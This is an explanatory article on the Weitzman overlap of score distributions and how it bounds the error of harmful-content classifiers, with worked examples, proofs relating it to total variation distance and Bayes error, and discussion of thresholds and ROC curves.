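# The Weitzman overlap of score distributions as a limit on harmful-content classifiers

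## How a harmful-content filter scores and flags inputs

A harmful-content classifier is a program that gives a numerical score to a piece of text, such as a question to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. Any text the classifier scores is called an input, even if a chatbot wrote it. Whoever runs the classifier decides what counts as harmful. A discussion forum might look for harassment, and an AI company might look for help with building a biological weapon. A classifier meant to stop people from doing harm with an AI model is also called a misuse filter. Some harmless inputs get high scores and some harmful ones get low scores, and the Weitzman overlap measures how much the two groups' scores overlap.

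### The three common forms

The traditional filter is a separate moderation model that only scores content. Its developers collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe according to a written policy, and train the model to tell the two groups apart. The model never receives the policy itself, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), and learns it indirectly from what the unsafe examples have in common. These models can be quite small. The baselines in *Prefix Probing* (2025) range from 22 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network.

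OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes the company's free moderation model. The model gives a text or image a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harm. In the guide's example, the model gives a still from a war film 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't.

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also filter harmful content when prompted to act as a judge. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. The model takes a written policy and a text, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An operator can change what the filter catches by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. The main drawback is the computing power required. OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. It also found that classifiers trained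 on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better than a judge working from the policy alone.

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" isn't yet a score, but there is a simple way to get one. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a number, or logit, for each word it could produce next. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, take the logits $z$ for the answers "unsafe" and "safe" and turn them into a probability:

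$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

If the logit for "unsafe" is 3 and the logit for "safe" is 1, the score is about 0.88.

The type of filter that needs the least computation is an activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes while processing a text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe several designs for Google's Gemini models. For each token (a word or part of a word), the simplest design multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the whole text. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's, which they estimate at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model judge needs. The probes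 in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the size of the model whose activations they use.

Companies often combine these methods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers scan every conversation with the model for material related to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity. Anything they flag goes to a language model, which assigns the reply to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, probes also monitor Astra's activations while it writes. If a probe fires, the reply stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check decides whether it is harmful.

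Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. The probe doesn't refuse anything itself, so the system can tolerate many false alarms, which use some computing power but which the user never notices.

An operator can block a flagged input, send it to a human reviewer, or hand it to a weaker model. Anthropic does the last of these with many biology questions sent to its model Fable 5. Operators can also count flags against the account that triggered them. OpenAI reviews accounts that exceed certain risk levels and may restrict them or, in more serious cases, suspend or ban them.

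### Thresholds and the two mistakes

Someone has to choose a threshold, and the filter flags every input that scores at or above it.

The same score can lead to different decisions under different thresholds. Ding and colleagues' filter scores risk from 0 to 100, and they suggest a threshold of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A text that scores 50 would fail under the strict and moderate thresholds and pass under the loose one. An operator can also use more than one threshold. The filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which screens prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.43. Of the remaining prompts, it sends those with no label probability above 0.55 to review and allows the others.

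A filter that scores a reply one token at a time needs a more complicated flagging rule. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a single threshold would flag isolated spikes, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores could never catch a very short harmful reply. Their filter stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. Other designs take the average or highest token score for each input and apply an ordinary threshold to it.

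Whatever the threshold, a filter can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a benign input, which is a false positive, or it can let a harmful one through, which is a miss (or false negative). Suppose an operator tries a filter on 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful inputs, with the threshold at 1, and gets these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benign inputs | 159 (false positives) | 841 |
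| 1,000 harmful inputs | 841 | 159 (misses) |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the filter flags, here 15.9%. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, here 84.1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it does not flag, here the remaining 15.9%. Each rate uses only one row of the table.

Missing harmful requests and blocking legitimate ones both matter in practice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and it accepted that this would frustrate many legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the cybersecurity safeguards might mistakenly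 flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

These mistakes are hard to avoid because harmful and benign inputs can look very alike. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds and a security engineer who asks how an attack works in order to fix the vulnerability. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A filter that gives high scores to dangerous biology will probably give fairly high scores to some vaccine research too.

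### Scores as two distributions

We can see what a threshold does by drawing a histogram of the scores. For the 1,000 benign inputs, we divide the range of scores into narrow bins and draw a bar over each bin to show how many inputs fall in it. We then scale the bars so that their total area is 1. As the number of inputs grows and the bins narrow, the tops of the bars usually settle into a smooth curve, the probability density of the score. The area under the curve between two scores is the probability that a benign input's score falls between them. We call the benign density $f_0$ and the harmful density, constructed the same way from harmful inputs, $f_1$.

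For a threshold $t$, the two rates are the areas under these curves from $t$ upwards:

$$\text{FPR}(t) = \int_t^\infty f_0(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{TPR}(t) = \int_t^\infty f_1(s)\,ds$$

The numbers in the table come from a made-up example chosen to make the calculations easy. Benign scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful scores follow the same curve shifted two units to the right, so their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is still 1.

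With the threshold at 1, the filter flags a benign input when its score is at least one standard deviation above the benign mean. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens to about 15.9% of benign inputs. The filter misses a harmful input when its score is more than one standard deviation below the harmful mean, which by symmetry also happens about 15.9% of the time.

When scores are grouped into bins 0.1 wide, the bin centred on 0 holds about 40 of the 1,000 benign inputs and only 5 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The bin centred on 1 holds about 24 of each, so if you know only that one of these 2,000 inputs scored 1, you can't tell which group it belongs to.

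Scores in this example can be negative or greater than 1, unlike the probabilities that many filters report. This doesn't affect which inputs a filter can flag. The probes of Kramár and colleagues compute a raw score of any size and then convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. The function keeps the scores in the same order, so a threshold of 1 on the raw scale flags the same inputs as a threshold of about 0.73 on the converted scale.

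Moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve extends this table to every possible threshold. Each threshold gives one point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more inputs, both harmful and benign, as Google's *ROC curve* page explains, so the point moves up and to the right. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the filter flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. If harmful and benign inputs had the same score distribution, the score would be useless and the curve would be a straight diagonal between those corners. A good score moves the curve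 towards the top left, where the filter catches nearly all harmful inputs and flags few benign ones.

The threshold in use, together with its two rates, is the filter's operating point. One way to choose it is to fix the false-positive rate first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the threshold for one of Anthropic's filters so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs a threshold of about 3.1, and the filter then catches only 14% of harmful inputs. (That 14% is a fact about the made-up bell curves and has no bearing on how well Anthropic's filter works.)

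Another way to set the threshold is to weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is and minimize the weighted total. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. For harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, they gave false positives less than half the weight of a miss. Applying the ten-to-one weighting to the two rates in the running example moves the threshold to about 2.15. The false-positive rate falls to 1.6%, but the filter misses 56% of harmful inputs.

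The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful. In the 1,000-and-1,000 table it is 50%, far higher than anyone would expect in a chatbot's ordinary traffic. The base rate also depends on how severe a text must be for the operator to count it as harmful. Half of the texts in the test set that Ding and colleagues built are benign, and the other half are spread evenly over four levels of severity. Under their strict policy all four levels count as harmful, so the base rate is 50%, while under their loose policy only the top two do, so it is 25%. If each group's score distribution and the threshold stay fixed, changing the mix of benign and harmful inputs doesn't affect the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from benign inputs, or the detection rate, which is calculated only from harmful ones. It does change the share of flagged inputs that are harmful.

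With equal groups and a threshold of 1, the filter in the running example gets 318 of 2,000 inputs wrong. An operator who finds that too many could try a different threshold, or replace the single threshold with a rule that flags only certain bands of scores. Neither change would remove the overlap between the two histograms, which limits how well any rule based on these scores can do. The bin around 1, for example, would still hold as many benign inputs as harmful ones.

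## The Weitzman overlap and the smallest possible error

Suppose we draw the benign and harmful score curves on the same axes and, at every score, keep only the lower of the two. The area under what remains is the Weitzman overlap, or OVL:

$$\text{OVL} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \min\{f_0(s), f_1(s)\}\,ds$$

The area under each full curve is 1, so the overlap lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two groups never get the same scores, and 1 if their scores follow the same distribution. A smaller overlap is better for a filter.

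In the running example, the curves cross at a score of 1, halfway between the two means. The harmful curve is lower to the left of 1, and the area under that part of it is 0.159, which is the miss rate for a threshold of 1. The benign curve is lower to the right of 1, and the area under that part is also 0.159, which is the false-positive rate. The overlap is the sum of the two areas, which is 0.317 when calculated from their unrounded values.

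There is a short formula for any two normal curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, which Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo (2026), in *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient*, give alongside a longer one for unequal standard deviations. If the means are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$,

$$\text{OVL} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

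where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$. With means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, this is $2\,\Phi(-1) = 0.317$.

### Where the measure came from

The measure began as a way to compare family incomes. Ginzberg and Hiestand (1968), in *Mobility in the Negro Community*, a paper for the US Commission on Civil Rights, asked how to tell whether the gap between Black and white Americans was closing. Most comparisons used averages or medians, which made the two populations look as if they stood on separate levels, though their incomes overlapped over a broad range. Ginzberg and Hiestand knew of no statistic that summarized the overlap and suggested calling such a statistic "a measure of integration".

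Two years later, Murray S. Weitzman's technical paper for the US Census Bureau, *Measures of overlap of income distributions of white and negro families* (1970), introduced the measure now named after him. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, also credit the statisticians Gini and Livada with early work on the idea.

*Trends in the Stratification of the Black Community* (Schmid, 1974), a sociology thesis, shows how to calculate the overlap by hand. Schmid took the Census Bureau's 1971 figures for Black and white families in 18 income classes and wrote down the smaller of the two groups' percentages in each class. For example, 2.9% of Black families and 1.3% of white families had incomes under $1,000, so that class contributed 1.3%. Between $15,000 and $24,999 the figures were 9.5% and 20.6%, so that class contributed 9.5%. The 18 contributions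 add up to 71.7%, an overlap of about 0.72.

Schmid also compiled a longer series that groups Black families with other non-white families. In this series, the overlap rose from 0.62 in 1947 to 0.74 in 1971, while the ratio of median incomes rose from 0.51 to 0.63.

Statisticians later studied the measure in its own right. Inman and Bradley (1989), in *The overlapping coefficient as a measure of agreement between probability distributions*, studied how to estimate it for two normal distributions, and *Beyond Pairwise* (2026) lists later uses in economics, medicine and ecology. The medical use is the closest to content filtering. Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues apply the overlap to blood glucose as a marker of diabetes. Healthy people and people with diabetes each have a distribution of glucose levels, and the less the two overlap, the better glucose works as a test, just as a filter works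 better when its scores for harmful and harmless content overlap less.

### Changing the scale of the scores

The overlap doesn't depend on the scale a filter uses for its scores. Let $u = g(s)$ be the new score, where $g$ is smooth and strictly increasing, so that a higher old score always means a higher new one. Stretching the axis by a factor of $g'(s)$ lowers both curves by the same factor, and the new densities are $f_0(s)/g'(s)$ and $f_1(s)/g'(s)$. The curve that was lower before is still lower. A small step $ds$ on the old scale becomes a step $du = g'(s)\,ds$ on the new one, so

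$$\int \min\left\{\frac{f_0(s)}{g'(s)}, \frac{f_1(s)}{g'(s)}\right\} g'(s)\,ds = \int \min\{f_0(s), f_1(s)\}\,ds = \text{OVL}$$

If an operator turns the raw scores of the running example into probabilities with an S-shaped function, the curves change shape but their overlap is still 0.317.

The word "strictly" matters because a change that merges different scores can raise the overlap, though never lower it. If the filter reports only whether a score is at least 2, it flags 2.3% of benign inputs and 50% of harmful ones. The smaller of the two flagged shares is 2.3% and the smaller of the two unflagged shares is 50%, so the overlap of the verdicts is 0.523. An income class that covers a wide range has the same effect, since the calculation ignores any difference between the groups inside the class.

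### Measures that are easy to confuse with it

Several other quantities have similar names or serve a similar purpose. Eidous and Magableh (2024), in *On Inference of Weitzman Overlapping Coefficient in Two Weibull Distributions*, list five "overlapping coefficients" for a pair of densities. All five equal 1 when the densities are identical, but they generally disagree otherwise. Here are four of them, with their values in the running example:

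| Measure | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | $\int \min\{f_0, f_1\}\,ds$ | 0.317 |
| Matusita, or Bhattacharyya | $\int \sqrt{f_0 f_1}\,ds$ | 0.607 |
| Morisita | $\dfrac{2\int f_0 f_1\,ds}{\int f_0^2\,ds + \int f_1^2\,ds}$ | 0.368 |
| Kullback–Leibler | $\dfrac{1}{1+\int (f_0-f_1)\log(f_0/f_1)\,ds}$ | 0.200 |

A reader who sees "overlap: 0.6" therefore needs to know which formula produced it. A Bhattacharyya overlap of 0.607 indicates a much better filter than a Weitzman overlap of 0.607.

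Another drawback of Morisita's measure for filter scores is that it depends on their scale. Squaring the densities gives extra weight to places where scores bunch together, and changing the scale moves those places. In the running example, the measure is 0.368 on the raw scores. It falls to 0.270 if we convert the scores to probabilities with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, although the filter can flag exactly the same inputs as before.

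The Szymkiewicz–Simpson coefficient, which people often call simply "the overlap coefficient", isn't about densities at all. It compares two sets $A$ and $B$ by dividing the number of items they share by the size of the smaller set:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

This coefficient ignores how often each item occurs. If a filter gives scores from 1 to 4 and both groups contain at least one input with each score, the two sets of scores are identical and the coefficient is 1. This holds even if nearly all the benign inputs score 1 and nearly all the harmful ones score 4, when the Weitzman overlap would be close to 0.

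### The link to total variation distance

The total variation distance, or TV, approaches the same question from the other side and measures how far apart two distributions are. Take any set of scores $A$, and let $P_0(A)$ and $P_1(A)$ be the shares of benign and harmful inputs whose scores fall in it. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these shares that any choice of $A$ can produce:

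$$\text{TV} = \max_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)|$$

If a filter flags exactly the scores in $A$, then $P_1(A)$ is its detection rate and $P_0(A)$ is its false-positive rate. For a single threshold, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is Youden's $J$. Total variation distance is the largest value of this difference over all sets of scores, including sets made of several separate bands.

The overlap and the total variation distance always add up to 1. The proof starts from a fact about any two numbers $a$ and $b$:

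$$\min(a,b) = \frac{a+b-|a-b|}{2}$$

If $a$ is the smaller number, then $|a-b| = b-a$, and the right-hand side is $(a+b-b+a)/2 = a$. The same argument works with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Now put $f_0(s)$ and $f_1(s)$ in place of $a$ and $b$ and integrate over all scores. Each density integrates to 1, so

$$\text{OVL} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1 - \int |f_0-f_1|\,ds\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\int |f_0 - f_1|\,ds$$

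It remains to show that the last term, half the area between the curves, is the total variation distance. Let $A^*$ be the set of scores at which $f_1$ is greater than $f_0$. For any set $A$,

$$P_1(A) - P_0(A) = \int_A (f_1-f_0)\,ds \le \int_{A^*} (f_1-f_0)\,ds$$

The inequality holds because we can turn $A$ into $A^*$ in two steps, neither of which lowers the integral. First we remove from $A$ every score where $f_1 - f_0$ is zero or negative. Then we add every score outside $A$ where $f_1 - f_0$ is positive. So no set gives a larger value of $P_1 - P_0$ than $A^*$ does.

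Both densities have total area 1, which means that the area by which $f_1$ exceeds $f_0$ on $A^*$ must equal the area by which $f_0$ exceeds $f_1$ elsewhere. Each of these areas is half of $\int |f_0-f_1|\,ds$. The same reasoning with the groups swapped shows that $P_0(A) - P_1(A)$ can't exceed this value either. The largest possible difference is therefore exactly half the area between the curves, and

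$$\text{OVL} = 1 - \text{TV}$$

The argument also holds for a filter that gives each input a list of scores instead of a single score. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (2022) states the identity for densities in any number of dimensions.

In the running example we can find $A^*$ from the likelihood ratio, which is the harmful density divided by the benign density at a given score. For these two bell curves it is

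$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = e^{2s-2}$$

This is greater than 1 exactly when $s$ is greater than 1, so $A^*$ is the set of all scores above 1. The detection rate there is 0.841 and the false-positive rate is 0.159. The difference between the unrounded rates is 0.683, which is $1 - 0.317$.

The income figures also fit the identity. In the income classes that held a larger share of Black families than of white families, the differences between the two shares add up to 28.4 percentage points. Adding the 71.7% overlap gives 100.1%, which is 100% apart from rounding.

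### The smallest error when the groups are equally common

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any decision rule can reach, given the two score distributions and the base rate. Suppose that half of all inputs are harmful and the rule flags the scores in $A$. It makes a mistake on a share $P_0(A)$ of the benign half and a share $1-P_1(A)$ of the harmful half, so its error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}P_0(A) + \frac{1}{2}\bigl(1-P_1(A)\bigr) = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 - \bigl[P_1(A)-P_0(A)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

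To make this small we have to make the bracket large, and we have just seen that the bracket is never greater than TV. The smallest possible error is

$$\frac{1-\text{TV}}{2} = \frac{\text{OVL}}{2}$$

and the rule that achieves it flags every score at which the harmful density is higher than the benign one. Pastore and Calcagnì make the same connection by splitting the overlap into two integrals, one for each kind of mistake. The overlap is the false-positive rate of this best rule plus its miss rate, and averaging the two rates gives the error.

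In the running example, the Bayes error is 15.9%. With 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful inputs, a threshold of 1 makes about 317 mistakes on average, and no other rule based on the same scores would average fewer. Doing better requires a different score or more information about the inputs.

Many evaluations report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign inputs that the filter does not flag. Its highest possible value is $1 - \text{OVL}/2$, which is 84.1% in the running example. Balanced accuracy gives the harmful and benign groups equal weight whatever their sizes, so this maximum does not depend on the proportion of harmful inputs.

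For two bell curves with the same spread, the error falls as the means move apart, but each extra standard deviation of distance lowers it by less than the one before:

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | OVL | Bayes error at equal base rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.617 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0.317 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.134 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.046 | 2.3% |

An operator who wanted a Bayes error of 1% would need a distance of about 4.7 standard deviations.

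With more than two groups, such as benign text and two kinds of harmful text, the overlap no longer determines the smallest possible error. *Beyond Pairwise* extends the overlap in the natural way, by taking the minimum of all the densities at each score. If the two harmful kinds had identical score distributions and benign text never shared a score with them, that minimum would be 0 everywhere, so the three-way overlap would be 0. But if the three groups were equally common, the best rule for sorting text into them would still get a third of it wrong, because it could only guess between the harmful kinds.

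The area under the highest curve does determine the smallest possible error. *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (2026) calls this area the underlap. When the groups are equally common, dividing the underlap by the number of groups gives the best possible accuracy. For two groups, the underlap is $2 - \text{OVL}$, so the best possible accuracy is $1 - \text{OVL}/2$, as before.

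### A small example by hand

Suppose that filter A gives every input a whole-number score from 1 to 4. Sums replace integrals, and the calculation fits in a table:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benign inputs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of harmful inputs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Smaller share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Difference, ignoring sign | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

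The overlap is 0.5. Half the total difference is also 0.5, so TV is 0.5, and the overlap and TV add up to 1. Harmful inputs have the larger share at scores 3 and 4, so the filter should flag those scores. With 100 inputs of each kind, it flags 20 benign inputs and misses 30 harmful ones. That is 50 mistakes in 200, or 25%, which is half the overlap.

### Other base rates

In most settings the groups aren't equally common. Let $\pi_1$ be the base rate, and let $\pi_0 = 1-\pi_1$ be the share of inputs that are benign. We can find the best rule by looking at one score at a time. If the filter flags inputs with score $s$, its mistakes there are the benign inputs, which contribute $\pi_0 f_0(s)$ to the error rate. If it lets them through, its mistakes are the harmful inputs, which contribute $\pi_1 f_1(s)$. The best rule takes the smaller of the two at every score, so

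$$\text{Bayes error} = \int \min\{\pi_0 f_0(s),\, \pi_1 f_1(s)\}\,ds$$

Flagging at random doesn't help. If a filter tossed a coin at some score, its average number of mistakes there would lie between the two contributions, so it would never be below the smaller one.

The best rule flags a score when $\pi_1 f_1(s)$ is greater than $\pi_0 f_0(s)$, which means the likelihood ratio is greater than $\pi_0/\pi_1$. If 10% of inputs are harmful, $\pi_0/\pi_1$ is 9. In the running example, the likelihood ratio $e^{2s-2}$ reaches 9 at a score of about 2.10. At that threshold, the filter flags 1.8% of benign inputs and misses 53.9% of harmful ones, for an error rate of 7.0%. Keeping the threshold at 1 would give an error rate of 15.9%, which is worse than the 10% from switching the filter off.

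The overlap doesn't determine the Bayes error once the base rate moves away from 50%. To see this, compare filter A with another filter, B, which has the same overlap:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter B, benign | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter B, harmful | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smaller share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At equal base rates, both filters have a Bayes error of 25%. If instead 100 of 1,000 inputs are harmful, filter A gives a score of 4 to 40 harmful inputs and 90 benign ones, so flagging even this highest score would add more errors than it removes. The best rule for A therefore flags nothing and misses all 100 harmful inputs, for an error rate of 10%. Filter B gives a score of 4 to 50 harmful inputs and no benign ones, so flagging that score misses only the other 50 harmful inputs, for an error rate of 5%.

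The overlap does still give a range. When harmful inputs are the minority, replacing both weights in the formula with the smaller one, $\pi_1$, can only lower the integral, and replacing both with the larger one can only raise it. The error also can't exceed $\pi_1$, since a filter that flags nothing does that well. So

$$\pi_1 \cdot \text{OVL} \;\le\; \text{Bayes error} \;\le\; \min\{\pi_1,\ \pi_0\cdot\text{OVL}\}$$

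With an overlap of 0.5 and a base rate of 10%, the smallest possible error is between 5% and 10%. Filter B is at the bottom of this range and filter A is at the top, so the range can't be narrowed further from the overlap alone. Of two filters with the same published overlap, one can catch half of all harmful inputs with no false alarms while the other is no more accurate than having no filter.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

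Error rates treat a false positive and a miss as equally bad. Suppose instead that each false positive costs $c_F$ and each miss costs $c_M$, in whatever units the operator likes. The argument is the same as before, one score at a time, and the lowest possible average cost per input is

$$\int \min\{c_F\,\pi_0 f_0(s),\; c_M\,\pi_1 f_1(s)\}\,ds$$

The best rule flags a score when

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{c_F\,\pi_0}{c_M\,\pi_1}$$

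The threshold of 2.15 in the earlier example comes from weighting the two rates ten to one, which amounts to treating the groups as equally common and a false positive as ten times as bad as a miss. The likelihood ratio $e^{2s-2}$ passes 10 at a score of 2.15. At that threshold, ten times the false-positive rate plus the miss rate is 0.72, compared with 1.75 at a threshold of 1.

Costs and base rates affect the best rule only through the products $c_F\,\pi_0$ and $c_M\,\pi_1$. The best threshold rises as harm becomes rarer and falls as misses become worse relative to false positives. If 10% of inputs are harmful and a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, these effects cancel, and the best threshold in the running example returns to 1. If a false positive costs 1 unit, the lowest average cost is then $0.9 \times 0.317 = 0.286$ units per input.

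Whenever the two products are equal, the lowest cost is their common value times the overlap. The overlap is therefore the right summary for an operator who cares equally about the two groups as wholes, whatever their sizes. An operator with other priorities needs to know more about the curves, especially how much of each group lies in regions where the likelihood ratio is very high or very low.

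### Bounds from the Bhattacharyya coefficient

Sometimes the Bhattacharyya coefficient, or BC, is the only figure available. It is often easier to calculate than the overlap, because for independent scores the coefficient of the whole set is the product of the separate coefficients. The overlap has no such rule. BC doesn't determine the overlap, but it does limit it:

$$1-\sqrt{1-\text{BC}^2} \;\le\; \text{OVL} \;\le\; \text{BC}$$

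The upper limit holds because the smaller of two positive numbers is never greater than the square root of their product. Applying this at every score gives $\min\{f_0,f_1\} \le \sqrt{f_0 f_1}$, and integrating both sides gives $\text{OVL} \le \text{BC}$.

For the lower limit, we factor the difference between the densities as $f_0 - f_1 = (\sqrt{f_0}-\sqrt{f_1})(\sqrt{f_0}+\sqrt{f_1})$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the integral of a product is at most the product of the integrals of the squares. Therefore

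$$\text{TV}^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\int |f_0-f_1|\,ds\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{4}\int\left(\sqrt{f_0}-\sqrt{f_1}\right)^2 ds \int\left(\sqrt{f_0}+\sqrt{f_1}\right)^2 ds$$

Expanding the squares shows that the two integrals on the right equal $2-2\,\text{BC}$ and $2+2\,\text{BC}$. A quarter of their product is $1-\text{BC}^2$, so TV is at most $\sqrt{1-\text{BC}^2}$. The overlap is $1-\text{TV}$, so it is at least $1-\sqrt{1-\text{BC}^2}$.

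In the running example BC is 0.607, so the overlap is between 0.205 and 0.607, and the Bayes error at equal base rates is between 10.2% and 30.3%. The true Bayes error is 15.9%. For most purposes, the range is too wide to tell whether a filter is good enough.

Neither limit can be tightened without more information, because some pairs of distributions reach them exactly. If benign scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and harmful scores evenly from 1 to 3, OVL and BC are both 0.5. The lower limit is exact for a filter that reports only a yes-or-no verdict and has equal false-positive and miss rates. Cutting the running example's scores at 1 produces such a verdict. The overlap is still 0.317, but BC rises from 0.607 to 0.731 because the verdict discards detail that the overlap doesn't measure. With a base rate of 10%, the full scores allow an error rate of 7.0%, while an operator who sees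 only the verdict can do no better than flagging nothing, which gives an error rate of 10%.

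## Overlap, ROC curves and single thresholds

Half the overlap is the smallest possible error for a rule that may flag any set of scores, but a deployed filter usually has a single threshold. This restriction makes no difference for many score distributions, because the best set to flag is everything above one threshold. With other distributions, no single threshold comes close to the accuracy that the overlap allows.

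### Youden's J and the overlap

On the ROC plot, Youden's $J$ is the height of the curve above the diagonal. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) compares it with flagging at random. A filter that ignores the score flags the same share of harmful and harmless inputs, so its $J$ is 0 at any flagging rate. A $J$ of 0.3 means the filter catches 30 percentage points more of the harmful inputs than random flagging would at the same false-positive rate.

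Written with the two densities,

$$J(t) = \text{TPR}(t) - \text{FPR}(t) = \int_t^\infty \bigl(f_1(s)-f_0(s)\bigr)\,ds$$

As the threshold goes up, $J$ rises where the benign density is higher and falls where the harmful density is higher. It therefore peaks at a score where the two densities cross. In the running example, $J$ is 0.477 at a threshold of 0, 0.683 at 1 and 0.477 again at 2.

That peak of 0.683 is exactly $1-\text{OVL}$. The best set of scores to flag is still the one where the likelihood ratio is above 1, and if the ratio rises with the score, that set is simply everything above one threshold. So

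$$\max_t J(t) = \text{TV} = 1-\text{OVL}$$

Statisticians call this condition likelihood ratio ordering. It is a common assumption in work on ROC curves, and *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering* (2022) uses it to get better estimates of the curve and of $J$.

A slightly weaker condition is enough for the equality. Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues note that the equality holds whenever the densities cross only once, which for two normal curves means equal standard deviations. When the groups aren't equally common, a single crossing doesn't guarantee that one threshold is best. Suppose the likelihood ratio climbs to 12 as scores rise, then drops to 5 for the highest scores. One threshold is still best if the groups are equally common, but if 10% of inputs are harmful, the best rule flags only scores with a ratio above 9 and so lets the highest scores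 through.

### When the curves cross more than once

Suppose that benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as before, but harmful scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Harmful inputs now get both the highest and the lowest scores. The curves cross where

$$e^{-s^2/2} = \frac{1}{3}\,e^{-s^2/18}$$

which gives $s^2 = \frac{9}{4}\ln 3$, or $s = \pm 1.57$. The harmful density is higher outside these two points and the benign density is higher between them. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, an operator could use one threshold or flag both tails:

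| Rule | False-positive rate | Detection rate | $J$ | Mistakes in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag scores above 1.57 | 5.8% | 30.0% | 0.24 | 758 |
| Flag scores above 1.57 or below −1.57 | 11.6% | 60.0% | 0.48 | 516 |

The overlap is 0.52, so $1-\text{OVL}$ is 0.48, and only the second rule gets there. The best single threshold manages half of it.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the usual one-number summary of the curve, does even worse here. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Both groups' scores are symmetric around 0, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a useless score. The ROC curve is above the diagonal for thresholds above 0 and below it for thresholds below 0, and the areas between the curve and the diagonal cancel.

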